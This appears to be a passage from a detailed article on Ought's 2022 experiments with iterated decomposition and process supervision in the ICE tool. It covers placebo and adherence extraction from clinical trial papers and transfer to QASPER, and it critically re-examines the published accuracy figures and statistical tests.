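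A program can have both faults, and then the second appears only after the developer has repaired the first. The developer can save a round by running the answering step alone on paragraphs chosen by hand. If that step still describes the sugar pill when given paragraph 14, it needs a repair too.

Sometimes neither step is at fault. If the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped paragraph 14, the table will have no row for it, and changing a prompt won't restore it. The tutorial's answer about the study population, which broke off after "at least 38", may have a similar cause. The prompt in the trace would show whether the paragraph itself ended there or the model stopped too soon.

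The trace contains the prompt and the 18%, but not the reason the model produced that figure. The developer's theory about the missing word is therefore a guess, which they can test by changing the prompt and running the program again. ICE keeps a cache of past model calls, which can make such tests cheaper. For example, a developer who has changed only the answering prompt should not have to pay for the 40 selection calls again.

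### Other tools in 2022

Several other tools for chaining model calls appeared the same year. Reppert and colleagues describe LangChain, by Harrison Chase, as a Python library for applications that link language models to one another or to other sources of expertise. Dust, by Stanislas Polu, was a web service and programming library for designing and launching such applications. PromptChainer and AI Chains let people assemble chains in a visual editor, but their code was not public.

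*Language Model Cascades*, by David Dohan and colleagues, took a more mathematical approach. It treats a chain of model calls as a probabilistic program, a program that draws some of its values at random from probability distributions. A model's reasoning is one such value, since the same prompt can produce different reasoning each time, and the final answer depends on that reasoning. Dohan and colleagues used this framework to describe several existing techniques, including chain of thought and the use of a second model to check answers. They also released software for writing such programs.

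All of these tools could help a developer build a chain. ICE also ran chains, but Ought designed it mainly for finding out why a chain had failed. The two purposes overlapped. Chase and Polu both gave Ought feedback on its paper.

### Where the method fits within process supervision

Reppert and colleagues distinguish forms of process supervision by four features of the process (the explicit reasoning that leads to an answer) and three features of the supervision.

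| Feature | What can vary | Ought's case studies |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Whether the answer really depends on the recorded reasoning | The answering call works from the output of earlier calls |
| Content | What the steps do, such as taking in more text, using tools or applying several criteria | Mostly, they help the model use a long paper |
| Designer | Who decides how to combine the steps: developer, user, model or a mixture | The developer, with occasional choices by the model |
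| Purpose | Better answers, an ideal form of reasoning, or steps that are easier to supervise | A balance of these aims |
| Goal of supervision | Improving the program, catching errors during a run, deciding whether to trust an answer, or producing a training signal | Improving the program |
| Supervisor | Developer, model or user | The developer |
| Ground truth | Whether the supervisor knows the correct answer | Always known |

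Causality is the least obvious of these. If a model writes its reasoning and its answer in one call, nobody can verify that the answer depended on the reasoning. To ensure that it does, a developer can pass the reasoning to a second call that has no other information from which to solve the problem. In the tutorial's chain-of-thought recipe, the second call also receives the question, so the model could ignore the reasoning and answer directly.

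Stuhlmüller and colleagues ran that recipe on a word problem in which Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The correct answer is 6 each, but the model answered 12. The recorded reasoning shows that it multiplied four by two to get eight batches, then gave each batch 24 cookies, so it counted the "two" in "two dozen" twice. A developer who knows the correct answer can find this mistake in seconds.

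Without the correct answer, supervision is much harder. Stuhlmüller and colleagues also gave a model the answer 6 and asked whether it was correct. The model gave a probability of 7%, which rose to 32% when the prompt included a correct solution. They then had it check each of the solution's four steps separately, assuming the earlier ones were right. The probabilities were 76%, 57%, 51% and 83%. Their product is only 18%, although every step is right. Longer solutions would tend to score even lower, and in the tutorial they ask readers to consider how anyone could then become confident in an answer by checking its steps.

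Iterated decomposition avoids this problem because the developer always has the gold standard. But Ought's main argument for process supervision concerned tasks such as long-range forecasts, where nobody can check the outcome in time. In the case studies, developers could check every outcome, and they used the steps to explain errors they already knew about. They therefore had little reason to examine the steps behind a correct answer. If a trial had no placebo and the selection step picked three irrelevant paragraphs, the program could still correctly report that there was no placebo. That answer would be scored as a success, and the developer following the loop would not be prompted to look at the trace.

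## 2022: deciding whether a trial used a placebo

Ought tried the loop on a task that it expected to be fairly easy. Given the full text of a paper, a program had to say whether each randomized trial in it used a placebo and, if so, what the placebo was. Reppert and colleagues wanted a task where decomposition was likely to succeed, so that any failures would be surprising and informative. A good score on this task is therefore weaker evidence for the method than a good score on a hard one.

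Stuhlmüller ran this case study. He and Byun demonstrated the program on 16 September 2022 at an online "lab meeting" Ought held for alignment researchers. The outline of the recording lists a discussion of the program's accuracy and the baselines, but no scores. Ought published the scores in January 2023.

### How Ought graded the two questions

Ought called the yes-or-no question "classification" and the other question "description". It graded each trial in a paper separately. For classification, the gold standard had two categories, "placebo" and "no placebo or placebo not mentioned". A program that found a clear statement that a trial was open-label would therefore give the same answer as a program that found nothing. If the trial had no placebo, both would be right.

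Ought scored descriptions only for trials that used a placebo. To count as correct, a description had to be reasonably accurate and complete compared with the gold standard. If the program had answered that there was no placebo, its description automatically counted as wrong. Reppert and colleagues say that human raters agreed strongly on both questions, though they give no figure.

Nearly every paper on a trial with a placebo mentions it. Trials without one are harder to identify. Some papers call the trial open, while others describe a procedure and leave the reader to infer that it involved no placebo. In one of these, researchers gave one of two groups of clinic patients computer training and a handout, and surveyed both groups. The word "placebo" can also appear in a paper on a trial that didn't use one. In a trial of peer support groups, the control group went on a waiting list, and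 the paper lists "the absence of an attention-placebo control condition" among the study's limitations.

Some placebo descriptions can be copied directly from the paper. In the azithromycin trial, for example, one sentence describes both the liquid and the bottle. For the trial whose participants guessed which arm they were in, the expert had to combine two passages. One lists the arms, two of which received a daily placebo, and the other reports the guesses. The gold-standard answer describes a daily placebo that participants could not distinguish from the treatment.

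### The placebos that the baseline missed

Elicit's select-then-generate program, the baseline, classified 34 of the 48 test trials correctly (71%). In all 14 errors, the trial had a placebo and the program failed to report one. The baseline found 6 of the 20 trials that had a placebo and classified the other 28 trials correctly. A program that always answered "no placebo" would have classified 28 trials correctly (58%), six fewer than the baseline.

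The errors came from the selection step, which passed only one paragraph to the answering step. In 10 of the 14 trials, that paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo. In the other 4, it mentioned a placebo without fully describing it, and the answering step still didn't conclude that the trial used one.

A trial of vitamin C for patients with sepsis and severe respiratory failure is an example of the latter. The ranker chose a paragraph that compares "the vitamin C group and the placebo group" on 46 secondary outcomes. Elsewhere the paper explains that 84 patients received vitamin C in a sugar solution and 83 received the solution alone. In a trial of an oxytocin nasal spray, the ranker chose a remark about the limits of a "placebo-controlled" approach and missed the sentence saying that the placebo contained every ingredient except the oxytocin. Reppert and colleagues attribute all 14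 errors to selection, because the ranker never found the clearest statement that there was a placebo. But the vitamin C paragraph shows that the trial had a placebo group, so the answering step was also at fault in these 4 cases.

The errors in description followed from the errors in classification. In 14 of the baseline's 15 failures to describe a placebo, it had already answered that there was none, so it never attempted a description. Of the 6 placebos that it found, it described 5 correctly. The developers needed a program that looked harder for evidence without starting to see placebos in the 28 trials that had none. (They drew the new design from papers in their development set, but the 14 and 15 errors in their diagnosis match the baseline's errors on the test set.)

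### The rebuilt program on the azithromycin trial

The developers noticed that nearly all the development papers describe the trial arms clearly, and that if there is a placebo, one arm is usually labelled as the placebo arm. They also noticed that many paragraphs contain some evidence about whether a placebo was used, and that this evidence sometimes conflicts. They built a branch of the program on each observation and then combined the branches' answers.

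Reppert and colleagues include a simplified run on the azithromycin trial. The branch that looks at the arms has five steps.

1. It finds the paragraphs that best answer the question of what the arms were. To do this it shows the model two paragraphs at a time and asks which is better, a design that Ought's tutorial had suggested as an exercise. Paragraph 12, in which the researchers assign communities to the drug or the placebo, beats paragraph 7, which is about earlier campaigns against the eye disease trachoma. From the best paragraphs the model lists two arms, azithromycin and placebo.
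2. It ranks the paragraphs again for each arm and has the model describe that arm. The second arm consists of communities that received the liquid without the drug, in an identical bottle.
3. It gives the model both descriptions and asks whether the paper used a placebo, with an instruction to answer "Unclear" if in doubt. The model answers "Yes".
4. It asks whether participants could tell which arm they were in. The model answers "Yes".
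5. Ordinary code combines the last two answers. It keeps the answer from step 3 unless participants could tell their arm, in which case it returns "Unclear". Here it returns "Unclear".

The answer in step 4 is wrong. The report of the trial, *Azithromycin to Reduce Childhood Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Keenan, Bailey and colleagues, 2018), states that participants, observers and investigators did not know the assignments. This statement is in the same paragraph as the one about the identical bottles, two sentences earlier. The researchers had given each community one of ten letters, five for the drug and five for the placebo, and only key staff knew the code.

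The other branch asks about every paragraph separately. For each one, the model reasons step by step about whether the paper used a placebo and then answers "Yes", "No" or "Unclear". The paragraph about the bottles gets a "Yes". Code then applies three rules in order:

- If any paragraph got a "No", the branch returns "No".
- Otherwise, if any paragraph got a "Yes", the branch returns "Yes".
- If neither rule applies, the branch returns "No".

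For the azithromycin trial, this branch returns "Yes". The program answers "Yes" if one branch returns "Yes" and the other doesn't contradict it. "Unclear" doesn't count as a contradiction, so the program correctly reports a placebo. It then describes the placebo the same way, by ranking paragraphs and answering from the best ones, and gets the liquid, the bottle and the label right.

The first of the three rules is strict because a single mistaken "No" overrides any number of correct answers. Suppose a paper has 40 paragraphs and the model wrongly answers "No" for 2% of them, independently. The branch would miss the placebo in 1 − 0.98^40, or 55%, of the trials that had one. The rule works only if the model almost always answers "Unclear" when a paragraph isn't about the control group, and the program's results suggest the model did.

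The rules also don't cover papers in which one trial has a placebo and another doesn't. In the simplified run, the model judges whether "the paper" used a placebo, so every trial in the paper would get the same answer from this branch. The program misclassified only one trial in the test set, so such papers must have been rare there, or the full program handled them in a way the simplified run leaves out.

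### A branch that did almost nothing

When Reppert and colleagues reviewed the traces in ICE, they found that the mistake in step 4 was typical. Each time the arms branch tentatively identified a placebo arm, the model then judged that participants could perhaps identify their own group, so the branch returned "Unclear" and never "Yes". Under the program's rules, its only possible effect was to contradict the other branch's "Yes" and turn it into "No". Nearly all of the improvement came from the branch that asks about each paragraph.

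The branch that didn't affect the answer used more model calls than the one that did. It finds the best of 40 paragraphs by comparing two at a time, which takes at least 39 comparisons, and it does this once to list the arms and once more for each arm. For a trial with two arms, that is at least 117 model calls, compared with 40 for the other branch.

In a forum comment, Stuhlmüller had written that Ought wanted reasoning that is legible, complete and "causally responsible for the conclusions", and gave the placebo question as an example of a task whose substeps Ought was recording. The arms branch is legible, and it is the one that resembles how a careful reader would reason, but the answer in the azithromycin run did not depend on it. Someone who opened that run's trace to decide whether to trust the answer would find an orderly argument about trial arms with a false step in it, and might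 reasonably lose confidence in the answer.

A developer can see this in the trace, as Ought's developers did. But in the loop, developers examine the traces of wrong answers, and the azithromycin answer was right. The faulty step remained in the program that Reppert and colleagues present as final. Repairing it might have made the arms branch start to contribute, but only one error remained in 48 trials, so the test set could hardly have shown the difference.

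### The scores

Ought also tested the baseline with a different ranker, which places a paragraph higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the sentence saying that the answer is not mentioned. The most direct alternative to decomposition put as much of the paper as would fit into one prompt. The developers asked the model whether the study was placebo-controlled and told it to think step by step, then asked for a summary answer of "Yes", "No" or "Unclear", and then for a one-sentence description. Another method used a set of keyword rules and made no model calls.

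The table gives the published percentages. The counts in brackets and the intervals in the last column, which use Wilson's method for a proportion, are calculated from them. Roughly speaking, each interval covers the true success rates compatible with a result on only 20 trials.

| Method | Classification (48 trials) | Description (20 trials) | 95% interval for description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit's baseline | 71% (34) | 25% (5) | 11–47% |
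| Baseline with the different ranker | 65% (31) | 10% (2) | 3–30% |
| As much of the paper as fits in one prompt | 69% (33) | 30% (6) | 15–52% |
| Keyword rules | 94% (45) | 10% (2) | 3–30% |
| Rebuilt program | 98% (47) | 65% (13) | 43–82% |

Reppert and colleagues use p-values to compare the rebuilt program with the baseline. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two programs were equally good. The p-value against the baseline was 0.0004 for classification and 0.025 for description. Against the single prompt, the values were 0.0002 and 0.06, so there is only suggestive evidence that the program describes placebos better than one long prompt.

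These figures match Fisher's exact test, which treats the two programs as if they had run on different trials. They ran on the same ones, so a better test would count the trials that only one program got right. Reppert and colleagues don't publish those counts, but the totals limit what they could be. For classification, a paired test would give a p-value between about 0.0002 and 0.001, which is convincing either way. For description, the p-value could be as low as 0.008, if the rebuilt program got right every trial that the baseline did, or as high as 0.10, if it got none of the baseline's five right. The first case is far more plausible. The size of the gain is still uncertain, since true success rates of 45% and 80% would both fit the result.

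The results cover 48 trials, but the paper's appendix describes a test set of 61 trials from 47 papers, and Reppert and colleagues don't explain what happened to the other 13. The missing trials can't reverse the classification result, because even if the baseline had been right on all 13 and the rebuilt program wrong on all 13, each would have scored 47 out of 61. Their effect on the description result is harder to judge, because nobody outside Ought knows how many of the 13 had a placebo.

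The improvement in description came mainly from finding more placebos. The rebuilt program made only one classification error, so it must have recognized at least 19 of the 20 placebos, and it described 13 of them correctly, about two-thirds. The baseline correctly described 5 of the 6 it found, but those six were probably the ones that papers describe most plainly. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the rebuilt program is worse at describing the placebos it finds, but it gives no evidence that it is better. Reppert and colleagues don't report what was wrong with the other descriptions, which would have been the natural starting point for another round of the loop.

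### Matching keywords

Once it was clear that asking about each paragraph had done nearly all the work, the developers wondered whether a much simpler algorithm could do the same. They wrote three rules that search the text for certain words:

1. If the paper contains words like "open-label", there was no placebo.
2. Otherwise, if it contains words like "placebo", there was one, and the first matching sentence is the description.
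3. If it contains none of these words, there was no placebo.

These rules have the same structure as the rules that combine the paragraph answers. Evidence against a placebo takes priority over evidence for one, and the default is that there was none. The only difference is that a word search replaces the model's judgement of each paragraph. Using the model's judgement classified two more of the 48 trials correctly, which could easily be chance (Fisher's test, p about 0.6). Both methods examine the whole paper, which the baseline didn't do, and this seems to explain most of the gain in classification.

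The keyword rules also beat the single prompt by 12 trials, although only the prompt used a large language model. The prompt was at a disadvantage because most papers were too long for the context window, so the developers had to cut text that may have included the relevant passage.

The keyword rules got only 2 of the 20 placebo descriptions right, against 13 for the rebuilt program, a difference too large to put down to chance. In the azithromycin paper, for example, the first sentence to mention a placebo is in the abstract and says that the researchers assigned communities to either the drug or a placebo, but not what the placebo contained. The model was therefore worth using to describe placebos, but it hardly helped to classify the trials. A cheaper program might have used the keyword rules to classify the trials and the model only to describe the placebos, but Ought reports no test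 of that combination.

Reppert and colleagues reply that keywords don't generalize to harder and more ambiguous tasks. Researchers nearly always use the word "placebo" for a placebo, but they describe adherence in many ways. In one of Ought's examples, all the adolescents in a study "completed all 3 study visits", and in another, 49 of 63 participants completed six weeks of treatment. Neither passage contains the word "adherence", and a rule that searched for "completed" would also pick up completed questionnaires. The reply is plausible, but it rests on examples like these, because Ought did not publish a score for keyword rules on adherence.

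## 2022: extracting trial arms and adherence

In its second case study, Ought asked a program to report adherence for every arm of every trial in a paper. Justin Reppert and Charlie George ran the study and mostly limited themselves to refinements that would work for any question. The placebo program, by contrast, had steps that made sense only for placebos, such as asking whether participants could tell which arm they were in.

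### Trials, arms and participant flow

Reports of randomized trials often include a CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) diagram, which shows how many participants remained at each stage from enrolment to final analysis. For the trial of pulsed electromagnetic field therapy, the diagram would start with the 286 people who expressed interest. Of these, 23 declined to take part, 133 did not meet the criteria on a questionnaire, 14 did not meet them at a clinical examination, and 8 withdrew. The remaining 108 started treatment, and 99 finished.

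In Ought's experience, about half of recent trial reports have a CONSORT diagram, and the diagrams are very often incomplete. Hopewell, Hirst and colleagues (2011), in *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials*, found diagrams in 263 of 469 reports (56%). The share was 62% in journals that endorse CONSORT and 29% in the others. Even a report with a diagram may include little about adherence. *Nonadherence to treatment protocol in published randomised controlled trials* reviewed 100 reports, of which 96 had a diagram but only 58 stated how many patients started their allocated treatment. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, added a checklist item on how researchers actually administered each treatment.

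A program that could produce complete diagrams would be useful to reviewers. Ought tried a limited version of this with three subtasks:

- **Experiments:** name each randomized trial in the paper.
- **Arms:** name the arms of each trial.
- **Adherence:** for each arm, describe how well participants kept to the treatment.

The first two are fairly easy to grade. The grader checks that the program has named every trial or arm in the gold standard and no others.

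Questions about adherence usually need a short narrative answer, and graders may disagree about what it should contain. In the electromagnetic therapy trial, 92% of patients completed the study, but on average they attended about 80% of the 168 planned sessions with the active device and 78% with the sham one. Either the completion rate or the attendance rate could count as adherence. Reppert and George expected that whatever worked for adherence would also help with other fuzzy questions.

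### A baseline that rarely found anything

The test set had 135 trial arms, and the papers gave information about adherence for only 56 of them. The correct answer for the other 79 was "not mentioned", so a program that always gave that answer would score 59%. Elicit's select-then-generate program, again the baseline, scored 53%.

Reppert and colleagues call this a reasonably strong baseline, but its errors make that doubtful. Of its 64 errors, 51 were false negatives (wrong answers of "not mentioned"), so it answered correctly for at most 5 of the 56 arms with information. At least 66 of its 71 correct answers were therefore "not mentioned".

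In all 51 cases, the error came from the selection step, which passed on a paragraph that didn't contain the answer. The developers then replaced this step with an oracle that always supplied the right paragraphs, which people had marked in advance. With the same answering step, accuracy rose to 77%. Better selection could therefore add up to 24 percentage points, and the developers worked on that first. The remaining 23% of answers would stay wrong until someone improved the answering step.

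### Fine-tuned classifiers

Ought first tried training a small model to recognize relevant paragraphs. Training usually takes many labelled examples, and Ought wanted a method that needed at most a few hours of an expert's time for each new question. It adapted T-Few, a recipe that Liu, Tam and colleagues had designed for training sets of 20 to 70 examples (*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, 2022).

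T-Few starts from T0, a version of T5 that its developers had trained further on many tasks phrased as prompts. It keeps the model's parameters fixed and learns a small set of multipliers that increase or decrease activations, the numbers a model passes from layer to layer as it processes text. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this method outperformed retraining the whole model while learning up to 10,000 times fewer numbers. Training raises the probability of the correct answer, as usual, but also lowers the probability of wrong ones, such as "no" when a yes-or-no classifier should answer "yes". Another adjustment stops the model from favouring answers because they are short.

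The recipe suited Ought because it fixes the training settings in advance, so developers don't need extra labelled cases to choose them. It also adds only a few multipliers for each task, so one copy of the model can serve many tasks.

The developers still needed examples of paragraphs about adherence, which are rare in any paper and slow to collect by hand. They ran several weak classifiers, including monoT5, over thousands of papers and kept the paragraphs that all of them classified as relevant. Experts then checked these, approving some as positive examples and rejecting others, which became "hard negatives". Hard negatives are valuable in training because they look so relevant that every weak classifier misclassified them.

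If the weak classifiers miss a paragraph that mentions adherence, it never reaches the experts, so the training set lacks the hardest positive examples. Ought expected this to be a problem, but the classifier did well anyway. Training raised its accuracy on a separate set of selection examples from 72% to 94%. The trained classifier, which used a three-billion-parameter version of T0, had an F1 of 0.77 at picking out a paper's adherence paragraphs, compared with 0.10 for Elicit's single top paragraph.

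When programs using these classifiers still failed, the usual cause was a missed paragraph (two-thirds of the failures in a development sample of only nine), so the developers tried to make the classifier more inclusive. One variant judged each sentence separately, with the rest of the paragraph as context, and selected the paragraph if any sentence passed. Another asked the question in several wordings and selected the paragraph if any of them produced a "yes".

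Reppert and colleagues nevertheless set the approach aside. It needed data and training for each task, and a "yes" from a trained classifier shows little about what in the paragraph led to it. They would consider the approach again for tasks that are hard to describe but easy to illustrate, or where a small model would save a lot of computing. Their published accuracy table has no row for a program built on the trained classifier, so the classifier's effect on final answers is unknown.

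They also wrote prompts for adherence. Plain instructions worked worse than prompts that imitated a kind of text in which careful answers are normal. One prompt was written as a chapter of an invented textbook on evaluating studies. It included worked examples using excerpts from four papers and left the model to continue with a fifth. Answers to textbook exercises seldom go beyond the text supplied, and the developers found that this format discouraged the model from making things up. Another prompt imitated a question on a statistics forum followed by "the best response", which improved the model's arithmetic. Both prompts took skill to write and were useful for only one question. Ought didn't test them systematically, partly because it expected later models to follow plain instructions better.

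### The perplexity ranker

Reppert and George wanted a selection step that needed neither training data nor a special prompt for each question. They took the idea from the baseline's answering step, which did comparatively well. If text-davinci-002 can detect that a paragraph lacks the answer, developers can also use it to rank paragraphs.

For each paragraph, the program fills in almost the same prompt as Elicit's answering step and then adds a ready-made answer: "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". The model doesn't write anything. OpenAI's service returns the probability that the model assigned to each token of the ready-made sentence, given all the text before it. If the tokens are x₁ to x_t, the program computes

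score = exp( (1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | everything before xᵢ) )

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities, the t-th root of their product. Perplexity is 1 divided by the score, so it is close to 1 when the probabilities are high and rises as they fall. A high perplexity means that the model is unlikely to say that the answer is missing, so the program ranks that paragraph as more relevant.

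Here is an invented example with a sentence of only three tokens.

| Paragraph | Token probabilities | Geometric mean | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the statistical methods | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.16 |
| Reports how many people dropped out | 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.52 | 1.91 |

The second paragraph has the higher perplexity and ranks first.

The real sentence is longer, so the scores are closer together. The prompt contains the sentence, so after the first few words the model can predict the rest with near certainty. Suppose the sentence has eleven tokens and each one after the first has a probability of 0.99. If the first has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.02. If the first has a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is still only about 1.3. The scores are still in the right order, but there is no obvious cut-off between relevant and irrelevant. Ought chose one by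 trying values on its data, slightly favouring recall. The same cut-off worked reasonably well across different questions, so Ought used it for every task.

The new perplexity ranker was better than monoT5 at distinguishing small but important differences in meaning. For a question about adherence in one arm, monoT5 often ranked a paragraph about adherence in a different arm highest. The perplexity ranker often placed such paragraphs below results for the correct arm that indicated adherence only indirectly.

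Unlike Elicit, the program passed on every paragraph above the cut-off, in the order they appeared in the paper. Some answers need several paragraphs, and passing on more also makes up for mistakes in the ranking. If the paragraphs don't all fit into the context window, the program can drop the lowest-ranked ones. On adherence, recall (the share of relevant paragraphs that reached the answering step) rose from 0.09 to 0.76.

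Part of that rise must come from selecting more paragraphs. Reppert and colleagues don't report a run in which monoT5 passes on several paragraphs, so it's unclear how much of the improvement is due to the ranker. On the placebo task, switching to the perplexity ranker had slightly lowered accuracy. The ranker also costs more to run than monoT5, since it sends every paragraph to a large model for each question.

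One advantage over the trained classifier is that developers can see why a paragraph scored well by looking at the model's most likely answer other than "not mentioned".

### Refinements on top of the ranker

The other refinements built on the perplexity ranker. In pruning, the model takes all the selected paragraphs together and narrows them down. Decontextualization adds missing background to paragraphs before the answering step. The developers tried demonstrations, which are worked examples, in both the selection and answering prompts. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers on the held-out test set.

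| Program | Experiments | Arms | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit's baseline | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| Perplexity ranker | 55% | 78% | 61% |
| Ranker and pruning | 60% | 70% | 54% |
| Ranker with demonstrations for selection | 65% | 72% | 55% |
| Ranker with demonstrations for selection, and pruning | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| Ranker and decontextualization | 65% | 75% | 54% |
| Ranker with demonstrations for answering | 70% | 86% | 70% |
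| Always "not mentioned" (calculated) | – | – | 59% |

On adherence, only two of the seven programs beat the one that never reads the paper. The perplexity ranker alone beats it by three or four answers out of 135.

Reppert and colleagues report 50 cases for experiments and 50 for arms, but this doesn't fit the scores. If each case is either right or wrong, every score out of 50 must be an even percentage, so 55% is impossible. The graders may have given partial credit, or the number of cases may be wrong. Every score for experiments is a multiple of 5%, which would fit 20 cases. The adherence scores do match their 135 cases.

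### Why pruning failed

The ranker evaluates each paragraph separately and errs on the side of including it, so the selected paragraphs may be redundant or irrelevant. Comparing them might show more clearly which ones contain the answer. The developers tried pruning the selection with worked examples and with step-by-step reasoning, but couldn't raise precision without losing a lot of recall.

On the experiments task, pruning raised precision from 0.14 to 0.29 and cut recall from 0.77 to 0.54. F1 rose from 0.24 to 0.38, but accuracy rose only from 55% to 60%. On the other two tasks, accuracy fell, from 78% to 70% for trial arms and from 61% to 54% for adherence. The answering step could already ignore most irrelevant paragraphs, so removing them helped little, while removing relevant paragraphs took away information it could have used.

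### Adding missing context

After selection improved, the traces in ICE showed errors in the answering step. Some came from paragraphs that made no sense on their own. For example, a paragraph might name two arms without saying which trial they belonged to or what the researchers did, so the model couldn't describe the arms properly.

Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) had studied this problem for single sentences in *Decontextualization*. They defined decontextualization as rewriting a sentence, using its context, so that it can be understood alone and keeps its meaning. Ought's version keeps the original wording and has a model insert the missing information in square brackets. In one example in the prompt, the context is that Lisa loves practical jokes, and the next sentence, "But sometimes she goes too far", becomes "But sometimes she [Lisa] goes too far". The examples get harder, and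 in the last one the model has to explain what "these different activities" were in a programme for very poor households.

Reppert and colleagues report that decontextualization raised accuracy from 40% to 65% on experiments and from 55% to 75% on arms. But those gains are over Elicit's baseline, and the program also had the better ranker. The fairer comparison is with the ranker alone, over which decontextualization raised accuracy by 10 points on experiments but lowered it by 3 on arms and 7 on adherence.

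The developers thought the additions only introduced noise for adherence because most of the relevant passages already made sense on their own. The additions could also be wrong. If the model attached a sentence about dropouts to the wrong trial, the answering step could not detect the error. The developers spot-checked additions in ICE but didn't measure how many were accurate.

### Demonstrations

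A more common problem was that the prompt didn't specify what sort of answer the developers wanted. Some papers said that adherence was generally good and then gave figures, but the program reported only the general statement because the prompt didn't indicate that the figures mattered.

The developers gave the model examples rather than more instructions. Each example consists of a question, a text, the excerpts from it that support an answer, and an expert's written answer. The expert doesn't need to know about language models or the program. Software then builds the prompt by placing several completed examples before the new question.

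The developers first tried prompts that included negative examples, paragraphs that didn't answer the question. They used paragraphs the expert hadn't marked, but these were often mislabelled, because experts mark enough text to support their answer and not necessarily every relevant passage. Prompts with only positive examples worked better.

For a trial of food supplements in nursing homes, the program without demonstrations said that both groups complied well with all the products. With demonstrations, it said that compliance with oral supplementation was good and that daily intake averaged about 400 kcal, which matches the gold standard. Even demonstrations chosen at random from the development set improved accuracy on all three subtasks. Reppert and colleagues found that the gains were larger on harder tasks and on those that depend on unstated background knowledge.

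They credit demonstrations with raising accuracy on adherence from 53% to 70%, but nearly half of that gain came from selection. The contributions of the two stages were:

| Subtask | Baseline | With the perplexity ranker | With demonstrations as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 40% | 55% (+15) | 70% (+15) |
| Arms | 55% | 78% (+23) | 86% (+8) |
| Adherence | 53% | 61% (+8) | 70% (+9) |

Selection therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the gain on arms and about half of it on the other two subtasks.

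Adding the same kind of examples to the selection prompt had mixed results. Compared with the ranker alone, it raised accuracy by 10 points on experiments but lowered it by 6 points on both arms and adherence. Reppert and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that, if every example has a real answer, the model assigns a lower probability to "not mentioned" for every paragraph. More irrelevant paragraphs would then pass the cut-off, which the developers had chosen without examples in the prompt.

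### The errors that remained

The best program made 40 errors on adherence, down from 64, and they were of different kinds.

| Type of error | Baseline | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| False negative: says "not mentioned" when the paper has the information | 51 | 18 |
| False positive: gives an answer when the paper has no information | 6 | 12 |
| Made-up answer | 4 | 0 |
| Missing information | 3 | 0 |
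| Irrelevant information included | 1 | 6 |
| Answer to a different question | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 64 | 40 |

(The baseline's rows add up to 65, one more than the published total.)

Overall accuracy understates the improvement on the arms that matter to a reviewer. The best program got at least 28 of the 56 arms with adherence information right, against at most 5 for the baseline. On the 79 arms without such information, it did no better than the baseline, and false positives doubled. This may be partly because none of the demonstrations showed the model a case where "not mentioned" was the right answer. In one false positive, the program accurately reported that 149 children had entered the study and that each was followed up for two years, but this doesn't show whether they took their treatment.

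The oracle's 77% score corresponds to 104 correct answers. If the oracle supplied no paragraphs for the 79 arms without information, the program would have got all of those right automatically. It would then have got only 25 of the 56 arms with information right, even with perfect selection. The best program got 28 of them right with imperfect selection, which suggests that the demonstrations improved the answering step considerably. Reppert and colleagues don't report a run that combines demonstrations with the oracle, so it is unclear how much the final program would have gained from better selection.

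A quarter of the remaining errors were answers that included irrelevant information or addressed a different question, and some of these depend on what counts as adherence. In one trial, three of 43 men dropped out, one because of compliance problems, one after a positive drug test and one after a car accident. The program listed all three, but the gold standard included only the first. Yet Ought's own textbook-style prompt counted all 14 withdrawals from the nutritional supplement trial, including a participant who stopped because of heartburn. In another trial, the gold standard answer was that adherence was "probably 100%", because the whole study took two hours and began immediately after randomization. The paper did not need to state this, so a program that looks for the paragraph containing the answer is poorly suited to finding it.

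## January 2023: transfer to language-processing papers, and how far the gains can be trusted

Reppert and George had chosen refinements that should work for any question, but had tested them only on clinical trials. They then ran the same programs on papers about natural language processing, using questions and answers written by people outside Ought.

### Questions from readers of the abstract

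Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021) built QASPER, a collection of 5,049 questions about 1,585 language-processing papers, which they describe in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*. They hired 25 graduate students and freelancers who regularly read such papers, showed them only a title and abstract, and had them write questions that the rest of the paper should answer. The question writers therefore did not know the answers, much like Elicit's users. A separate group of 51 then read the full papers, wrote the answers and marked the smallest set of paragraphs, tables or figures that supported each one.

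In the medical tasks, the developers asked the same few questions about every paper. In QASPER, about two-thirds of the questions make sense for only one paper, such as "What other political events are included in the database?" A developer can't tailor steps to such questions in advance, so QASPER is a fair test of general refinements.

It is also a hard test for a program that answers from a single paragraph. Among answerable questions whose evidence was all in the text, 55.5% needed more than one paragraph. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) reports a share of 43% in a filtered set of 4,303 questions, and found that a standard keyword ranker put a correct paragraph first for only 22.7% of them. Elicit's monoT5 is a better kind of ranker, but it faced the same problem.

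Ought sampled 100 questions. Like Dasigi and colleagues in their experiments, it left out questions that needed a table or figure, about 13% of the dataset. It also replaced the dataset's citation codes with ordinary bracketed numbers.

Reppert and colleagues list three kinds of answer (yes or no, excerpts from the paper, and free text), but QASPER has a fourth, "unanswerable", which makes up about a tenth of the answers. *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend*, a 2022 paper on a different question-answering program, explicitly excludes these. Ought may have excluded them too, but Reppert and colleagues don't mention it. If Ought kept them, a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored about 12%, compared with 59% on adherence. A good score on QASPER therefore requires a program to find answers.

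### The scores

Ought graded answers by meaning, as in the medical tasks, and also reported F1 for word overlap. The intervals in the table use Wilson's method, as do those for the placebo results.

| Program | Accuracy (100 questions) | 95% interval | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit's baseline | 38% | 29–48% | 15% |
| Perplexity ranker | 55% | 45–64% | 21% |
| Ranker and pruning | 53% | 43–62% | 20% |
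| Ranker with demonstrations for answering | 69% | 59–77% | 32% |

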